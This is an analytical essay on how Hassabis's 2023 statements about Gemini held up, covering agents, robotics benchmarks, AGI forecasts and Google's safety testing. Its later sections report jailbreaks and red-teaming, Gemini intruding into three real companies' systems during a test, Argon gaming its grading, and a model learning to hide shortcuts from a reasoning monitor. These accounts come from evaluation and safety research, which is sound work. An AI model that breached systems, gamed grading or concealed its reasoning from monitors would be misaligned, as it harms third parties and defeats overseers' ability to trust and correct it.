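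Longer context windows came first. Gemini 1.5, announced in February 2024, could take in up to a million tokens, about thirty times as many as Gemini 1.0. Agents followed on 11 December 2024, when Google announced Gemini 2.0 with several agent prototypes, including one that operates a web browser. Hassabis told Axios that week that users want a system to "actually go and be able to complete tasks for you" (*Gemini 2.0 is the next chapter for Google AI*, 2024). Axios judged that agents still needed to become more capable and accurate before they could work reliably with less supervision, much the same objection that Knight had raised a year earlier.

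In May 2026 Hassabis told Semafor that agents were "starting to work" and that coding was "starting to work properly". Google had shown its coding product Antigravity 2.0 building a computer operating system by itself for less than $1,000 at its developer conference that week. By his account, agents became useful about two and a half years after the WIRED interview, and programming was one of the first areas where they worked.

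Hassabis has partly revised his view of grounding as well. In a talk at Stanford that month, which McDowell (2026) published, he said that how well transformers handled language was probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years. He had not expected a system to learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world through robots or simulations. He suggested that language may carry more information about the physical world than linguists had thought, and that people who rate a model's answers may pass on some of their own grounding. For instance, a rater who rejects an account of water flowing uphill is correcting the model from experience. Hassabis called this a "very low bandwidth" channel.

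He still thinks vision will matter for planning at the highest level. He told Semafor that an AGI will have to understand the physical world, and that planning in images rather than text tokens is "almost certainly going to be needed", though he allowed that AI systems might get around it. This differs from his 2023 claim. A text-only agent that fixes software refutes the idea that useful agents need multimodality, but it is weak evidence about whether AGI does.

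### Robots, and the missing sense of touch

Google had begun combining language models with robots before Gemini. WIRED mentions Gato, which could stack blocks with a robotic arm, and RT-2, which Google presented in July 2023. To make RT-2, Google took models that could already answer questions about pictures and trained them further on recordings of a robot at work. Google wrote each movement as a short string of numbers giving the changes in the hand's position and rotation, how far to open the gripper and whether to stop, so RT-2 could produce movements the same way it produced sentences. In situations the robot data had not covered, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

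PaLI-X, one of the models Google used for RT-2, was stitched together, so stitching had not prevented useful grounding in a robot, even if it limited deeper reasoning.

The first robot model built on Gemini came 15 months after the interview. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that Google built on Gemini 2.0. The model takes camera images and an instruction and directly controls a robot's movements. In September 2025, Google DeepMind introduced version 1.5, which can reason before it acts. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that this version scored 0.83 for progress on familiar tasks but only 0.54 on tests that called for new kinds of movement. In April 2026, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reported that a companion model for reasoning about physical scenes had learned to read pressure gauges.

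Gemini Robotics 2 followed on 30 July 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) explains that this version controls a humanoid robot's whole body, while earlier versions controlled only the upper body. In one demonstration, a humanoid walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. Google divides the work between models. ER 2 watches the scene, breaks the task into steps and tracks progress, and a vision-language-action model carries out each step. ER 2 produces only text, so even in Google's robots, the model that moves the arms receives the plan in words.

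Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reproduces the success rates that Google DeepMind published:

| Robot | Task and success rate |
|---|---|
| Humanoid, using its whole body | Pick up an object from a shelf 76.3%, from a table 68.4%, from the floor 45.7% |
| Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb 92%, tie a rubbish bag 44%, close a ziplock bag 40%, screw in a bulb 36%, use a dustpan 32% |
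| Two arms with simple grippers | Insert a part precisely 89.6%, assemble tool kits 78.9%, pick up and place objects 74.2% |

The two light-bulb figures differ by 56 points for the same hand on the same robot. Utomo attributes the gap to alignment, because a robot can unscrew a bulb quite loosely but has to keep it aligned while screwing it in. People do this largely by feel, so touch might help a robot too. Google did not publish a comparison with and without touch sensors, so the figures don't show whether it does.

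The published inputs for these models do not include touch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists text, images, video and audio. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which covers the smaller model that runs on the robot itself, lists text, images and proprioception (measurements of the robot's own position and movement). Parada says the main movement model takes vision and language as input. Nearly three years after Hassabis said that a truly multimodal model should include touch, Google had not announced a Gemini model that did.

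Planning has weaknesses too. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports a test in which the model judges how far a task has progressed, choosing one of five levels for each video frame. It was right 57.4% of the time, better than the other models tested, but that still leaves many errors for a robot that has to decide when to move on. In another test, which Utomo also reproduces, ER 2 directed tasks successfully 60.0% of the time when a real robot model carried out its instructions, and 74.0% when a person controlled the robot remotely. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in movement, but about a quarter of the attempts failed even with a person at the controls, which suggests that better movement alone would not be enough.

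The need for specific training also limits the robots. Google taught them their demonstration tasks using human remote control, video examples and simulations, and Knight reports in WIRED that AI models cannot yet do a wide range of complex tasks without such training. Adapting to new hardware has become much easier, however. Parada writes that the on-device model typically needs fewer than 200 examples to work with an unfamiliar two-armed robot. On one such robot, it succeeded 75.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the previous version.

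### Hassabis's forecasts for AGI

In December 2023 Hassabis named abilities that AGI would need but did not give WIRED or Platformer a date. He expected progress to come from both larger models and new research. He repeated this two months later in Knight's WIRED article *Google's AI Boss Says Scale Only Gets You So Far* (2024), saying that planning and agent-like behaviour would not appear just from scaling up existing techniques. Reasoning models largely support his view, since they needed a new kind of training as well as more computing. In May 2025, in another WIRED interview with Knight, he said reaching AGI would mean improving abilities Gemini already had in early form.

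In an interview with Steven Levy that WIRED released in June 2025, Hassabis put the chance of AGI within five to ten years at about 50%. He said that current systems still had gaps in reasoning, planning and memory and could not come up with genuinely new scientific theories. Their inconsistency especially bothered him. Some could solve Olympiad problems, while other, similar systems still failed at school mathematics or miscounted the letters in a word.

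He has since come to expect AGI much sooner. At Stanford he expected it around 2030, give or take a year. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, October 2026) reported, based on a Wall Street Journal profile, that he now expected it within two to three years.

| Date of statement | Source | Forecast | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | WIRED (Levy) | About a 50% chance in five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
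| May 2026 | McDowell | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Kanchwala | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis's forecast has shortened partly because time has passed. If he had kept to the same dates, his five to ten years would have become roughly four to nine by October 2026. The latest range ends before the first one begins, so he has also changed his mind. The size of that change is uncertain because only the 2025 forecast came with a probability. Kanchwala also notes that the profile gave his estimate from earlier in 2026 as three to five years, while other outlets had quoted longer estimates from him.

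Hassabis has kept a demanding definition of AGI. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system could be extremely useful and disrupt many jobs long before it passed this test.

Hassabis also separates the arrival of AGI from its effects. He told Levy that factories and robots would still have to obey physical laws, so the full impact on the real world might take "another decade plus". At Stanford he was bolder, predicting ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), also consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast its effects arrive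 will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. On that view, a hospital could have an AI system that diagnoses better than its doctors and still need years to settle who is responsible for mistakes and how staff should work with it.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning would tend to produce such a gap because it improves a model most on tasks that a computer can grade. A forecast based on progress in mathematics and programming could therefore predict the full range of abilities in Hassabis's definition too early, unless skill in those subjects carries over to the other abilities or speeds up AI research.

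## Safety testing before release

In the WIRED article, Hassabis says that DeepMind's founders were discussing the risks of AI well before Google bought the company in 2014. He also says that Google has strong teams looking for bias, toxicity and "other kinds of safety", and that it is finalising its tests of Ultra for a release early in 2024.

The first statement is easy to believe. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, called AI the "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview. But the founders' concerns don't show how Google tested Gemini. The second statement is the hardest to judge, because "other kinds of safety" could cover almost anything. The third includes a date, which Google met by releasing Ultra on 8 February 2024.

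### Four kinds of test

In tests for harmful content, testers give a model sensitive or provocative requests. Raters or software then check the answers for problems such as insults, stereotypes and bad medical advice, and count how often the model breaks the developer's rules. These tests cover bias and toxicity, the two problems Hassabis names.

Red-teaming is an attempt to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. For example, a tester might hide a forbidden request inside a story, a trick known as a jailbreak. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks. Testers learn little from a refusal in such an evaluation, because they want to know what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

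Developers can also test whether a model pursues aims they did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates misuse, where a person uses an AI system to do harm, from misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. Content tests, red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations deal mostly with misuse. A model could do well on all of them and still cheat on a task when it expected nobody to notice.

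### What Google had published by launch day

The company announcement goes further than Hassabis does in WIRED. Pichai and Hassabis write that Gemini has had "the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date", and that Google has done new research on cyber-offence, persuasion and autonomy. Google also said it would share test results with the US government, in line with President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

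Google was holding Ultra back partly to complete trust and safety testing, which was the reason Platformer reported. According to Pichai and Hassabis, outside parties were still red-teaming the model, but Google was also refining it with further training and would give selected customers and developers early access to get their feedback.

The technical report has about four pages on responsible deployment, which describe tests by the Gemini team to improve the model, tests by a separate group on questions hidden from the developers, and tests by outside partners. The separate group's tests included some for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biohazards, persuasion and cybersecurity, but Google gave no results. Google also did not publish the targets that an internal safety council had set in areas such as child safety.

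The section gives figures only for Pro's factual accuracy. Special training cut the share of inaccurate answers from 7.9% to 3.4%. On a set of unanswerable questions, the share for which Pro responded that it could not answer rose from zero to 69% with this training. In a footnote, Google promised more details "ahead of the general availability of the Gemini Ultra model". Until then, readers knew roughly what process Google had followed but could not judge how safe Ultra was.

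Meanwhile, the public could already use Pro through Bard in more than 170 countries and territories. Google later reported that Pro and Ultra performed similarly in its safety tests for harmful text. If so, holding Ultra back did little to protect people from offensive answers, since Pro could already give them. The delay made more sense as a precaution against dangerous capabilities, because a larger model may have some that a smaller one lacks.

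### The updated report

Google posted a much fuller version of the report to the public preprint archive in early April 2024, about eight weeks after Ultra's release. It may have circulated the text earlier, since the report describes a paper that came out on 20 March as "upcoming".

Whether Google kept its promise also depends on what "general availability" means. From 8 February, anyone in the countries served could pay for Gemini Advanced, the chatbot that used Ultra. But the updated report describes wider access for developers as still to come, so Google was on time if "general availability" refers only to that wider access. The first subscribers probably didn't have the promised details when they signed up.

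| Kind of test | Report of December 2023 | Updated report |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | About 20 types of harm; accuracy figures for Pro | Methods and broad findings for text, images and video, with few violation rates |
| Red-teaming | States that teams inside and outside Google do it | Kinds of attack, numbers of testers and some weaknesses found |
| Dangerous capabilities | Three example areas, no results | Five areas, with a short summary of results for each |
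| Unintended aims | Nothing | A test of related abilities, but none of the model's aims |

According to the new material, simple jailbreaks worked on early versions, which answered requests that promoted violence, self-harm or dangerous substances. Safety training on text alone did not work for harmful requests that combined text with pictures, even though the model was natively multimodal, so Google had to create separate training examples for them. These findings count in favour of testing, because Google discovered the problems while it could still reduce them.

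The results of the tests for dangerous capabilities were mostly reassuring. Ultra could solve entry-level hacking exercises but struggled with exercises that required longer exploration and planning. Experts graded Gemini's answers to 50 hostile questions on each of three subjects, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Google concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

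The fuller account is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which came out on 20 March 2024, 41 days after Ultra's release. It covers four areas:

- **Persuasion and deception.** Paid participants talked one-to-one with a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to click a suspicious link.
- **Cybersecurity.** The model tried to break into practice systems and find a hidden piece of text.
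- **Self-proliferation.** The model, acting as an agent, tried to acquire resources or set up AI systems on other computers.
- **Self-reasoning.** The researchers checked whether the model would notice and change its own surroundings when this helped with a task.

An agent that fails a long task may have been close to success or nowhere near it. The researchers therefore divided tasks into milestones. They also had an expert choose the best of several next steps that the agent proposed, to see how much help it needed. For example, suppose the agent proposes eight steps at each of four points, and exactly one is right each time. If it chose at random, it would complete the whole task about once in $8^4 = 4{,}096$ attempts. These methods give testers a rough measure of progress long before an agent can succeed alone.

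Phuong and colleagues found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities in the Gemini 1.0 models, though they reported early warning signs. Agents built on the models were not close to succeeding at most of the self-proliferation tasks. Outsiders could not examine the methods when Ultra came out because the paper had not yet been published, though Google may have run the tests earlier.

### The pause on pictures of people

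On 22 February 2024, two weeks after Ultra's release, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Users who asked for historical figures had received images such as racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, explained the next day that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The feature had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. A few days later, Hassabis told a conference in Barcelona that he hoped to restore it within a few weeks. Google began restoring it in late August, for paying users and with a newer image model.

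The episode is relevant to tests for harmful content, particularly bias, which was one of the two problems Hassabis had told WIRED that Google's teams were looking for. It provides little evidence about Ultra itself, because the pictures came from Imagen 2, a separate image generator. Gemini's own image output was not yet available. The episode is also not relevant to whether Ultra could help a hacker.

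The faulty image feature shows how a product can fail even when its main model has been tested extensively. The model assessments in the updated report cover text that Gemini writes in response to text, images or video, but not pictures that another model generates for Gemini. A simple test for stereotypes might also have missed the fault. If testers had asked for pictures of doctors and counted how many kinds of people appeared, the feature would probably have scored very well.

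### Do the tests cover the risks?

The case for holding a model back is that testing before release should reveal serious dangers. The company can then fix them or keep the model private, and outsiders can confirm that it has done so. This works only if the tests cover the relevant risks, bad results affect the release, and outsiders have enough access to check.

Coverage is limited even for familiar risks. For one round of red-teaming on Gemini Advanced, 164 Google employees submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations. Suppose, generously, that none of them had gone wrong. If there are no failures in $n$ independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is

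$$p \le 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With $n = 1{,}400$, that is about 0.21%. A chatbot that held ten million conversations a day could have about 21,000 bad ones daily and still be consistent with the test. The true rate might be much lower, because testers ask harder questions than most people do, and Google also collected more than 100,000 safety ratings by other means. But some users will try to get bad responses for much longer than any employee did.

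If a model fails a task in a dangerous-capability evaluation, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. The dispute over MMLU showed how much the method can matter, since a better way of combining answers raised Ultra's score by five points.

Google did not report any test of Ultra's aims. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm through scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They tested how well it could evade oversight and reason about its own situation, and concluded that it was not capable enough to cause such harm. This argument avoids the difficult question of what a model's aims are, but it holds only while models are weak at these tasks.

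### Would a bad result stop a release?

When Google released Ultra, it had not published what level of danger would count as failing a test. It had also announced the release window before testing finished, so it evidently expected the tests to go well. Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* about three months after the release.

The framework is built around critical capability levels. Google DeepMind defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures to reduce it. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework three times:

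| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First set of critical capability levels |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommended security for each level, to prevent theft of the model; an approach to deceptive models |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added; more detail on deciding whether a risk is acceptable |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked capability levels added in some areas |

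The changes bring the framework closer to covering misalignment as well as misuse, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still describes the approach to misalignment as exploratory. Version 3.1 added a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model would need to deceive its overseers.

Google can still release a model that reaches a critical level. The framework calls for protections, such as stronger refusals or tighter security, and Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any critical level, but its ability to help with cyberattacks had risen significantly. Google kept the model on the market, tested more often and sped up its work on protections. This response was reasonable, but it does not show what Google would do if protections were not ready and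 a competitor was about to release a similar model.

In February 2025, Hassabis told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. McDowell reported that at Stanford in 2026 he spoke of a possible "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for "smart regulation". If competition can weaken safety standards, a company's promise to finish its tests before release is less reliable than a rule that also binds its competitors.

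### What outsiders can check

Google gave a few independent groups access to a December 2023 version of Ultra for several weeks. The groups designed their own tests and wrote their own reports. They could not examine the model's internal parameters, and they did most of their testing with the safety filters on. This is a reasonable way to judge what an ordinary user would see, but it is less useful for judging what someone who bypasses the filters could do. Google did not name the groups or publish their findings. Because it kept refining Ultra after launch day, the released version may have differed slightly from the one they tested.

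In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a safety report. Google regarded that version as experimental, which recalls the earlier ambiguity over "general availability". Fortune (2025) found that Google would not answer directly when asked whether government evaluators in the US or UK had received the model. Google published a short report about three weeks after the release. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan quote an AI governance expert who called the report "meager" and "worrisome".

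In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. PauseAI, the group behind the letter, campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI and sets out its case in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. That answers the charge that nobody outside the company looked at the model, but not the complaint that the public had to use it for weeks before being able to read about the tests.

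When Gemini 3 came out that November, Google published the safety report promptly, but a reader commenting on a review of it by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Google did not name its outside testers. The reader argued that named testers could have confirmed the basic facts themselves.

Outsiders have looked more closely at the argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) worked through four ways the model might cause harm and developed three of the most promising counterarguments. This kind of review tests the reasoning behind a safety claim as well as the scores. But the paper appeared in April 2026, about a year after the model's release, too late to reassure anyone deciding whether to use it at launch.

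### Harm during the tests themselves

Holding a model back for testing also assumes that it can do no harm during the tests. In May 2026 Gemini got into the protected systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test by Irregular, an outside testing firm. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), it guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public source in the other two. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Gemini had treated the sites as part of the test and stopped in each case when it identified the companies as real.

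If Adkins's account is right, the incidents are weak evidence that Gemini had harmful aims and stronger evidence of poor containment, since the model had access to the open internet while it was looking for ways into computers during the test. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents linked to Irregular, which says it has fixed the known problems.

The public learned of Gemini's part on 18 September from the Wall Street Journal, not from Google or Irregular. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. That may be a little harsh, because Irregular says it notified the laboratories in late July, which would mean Google was quiet for just under two months. Google did make sure the three companies knew.

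### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon before its general release, as it had with Ultra. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September, and Kavukcuoglu announced its general release on 13 October, 13 days later, compared with 64 days for Ultra. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that, between those dates, Google gave selected cybersecurity defenders a version without the usual guardrails. This was meant to let defenders find and repair faults before attackers had the same tool. It also meant that the first outside users had the least restricted version, so safety depends heavily on how well Google chooses them.

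This time Google published its safety findings on the day of general release, in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report runs to more than 90 pages and covers all four kinds of test. It has sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and on whether the model recognises a test or deliberately underperforms. Google also assessed the risk of losing control of the model, and checked for cheating and for actions that go beyond what the user asked. It found that AI was automating parts of its AI research but not yet speeding up the whole process significantly.

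*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. The paper also describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

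The model had learned from the penalty not to mention shortcuts in its reasoning, where a monitor would look for them. A tester who saw only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had become more honest. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.
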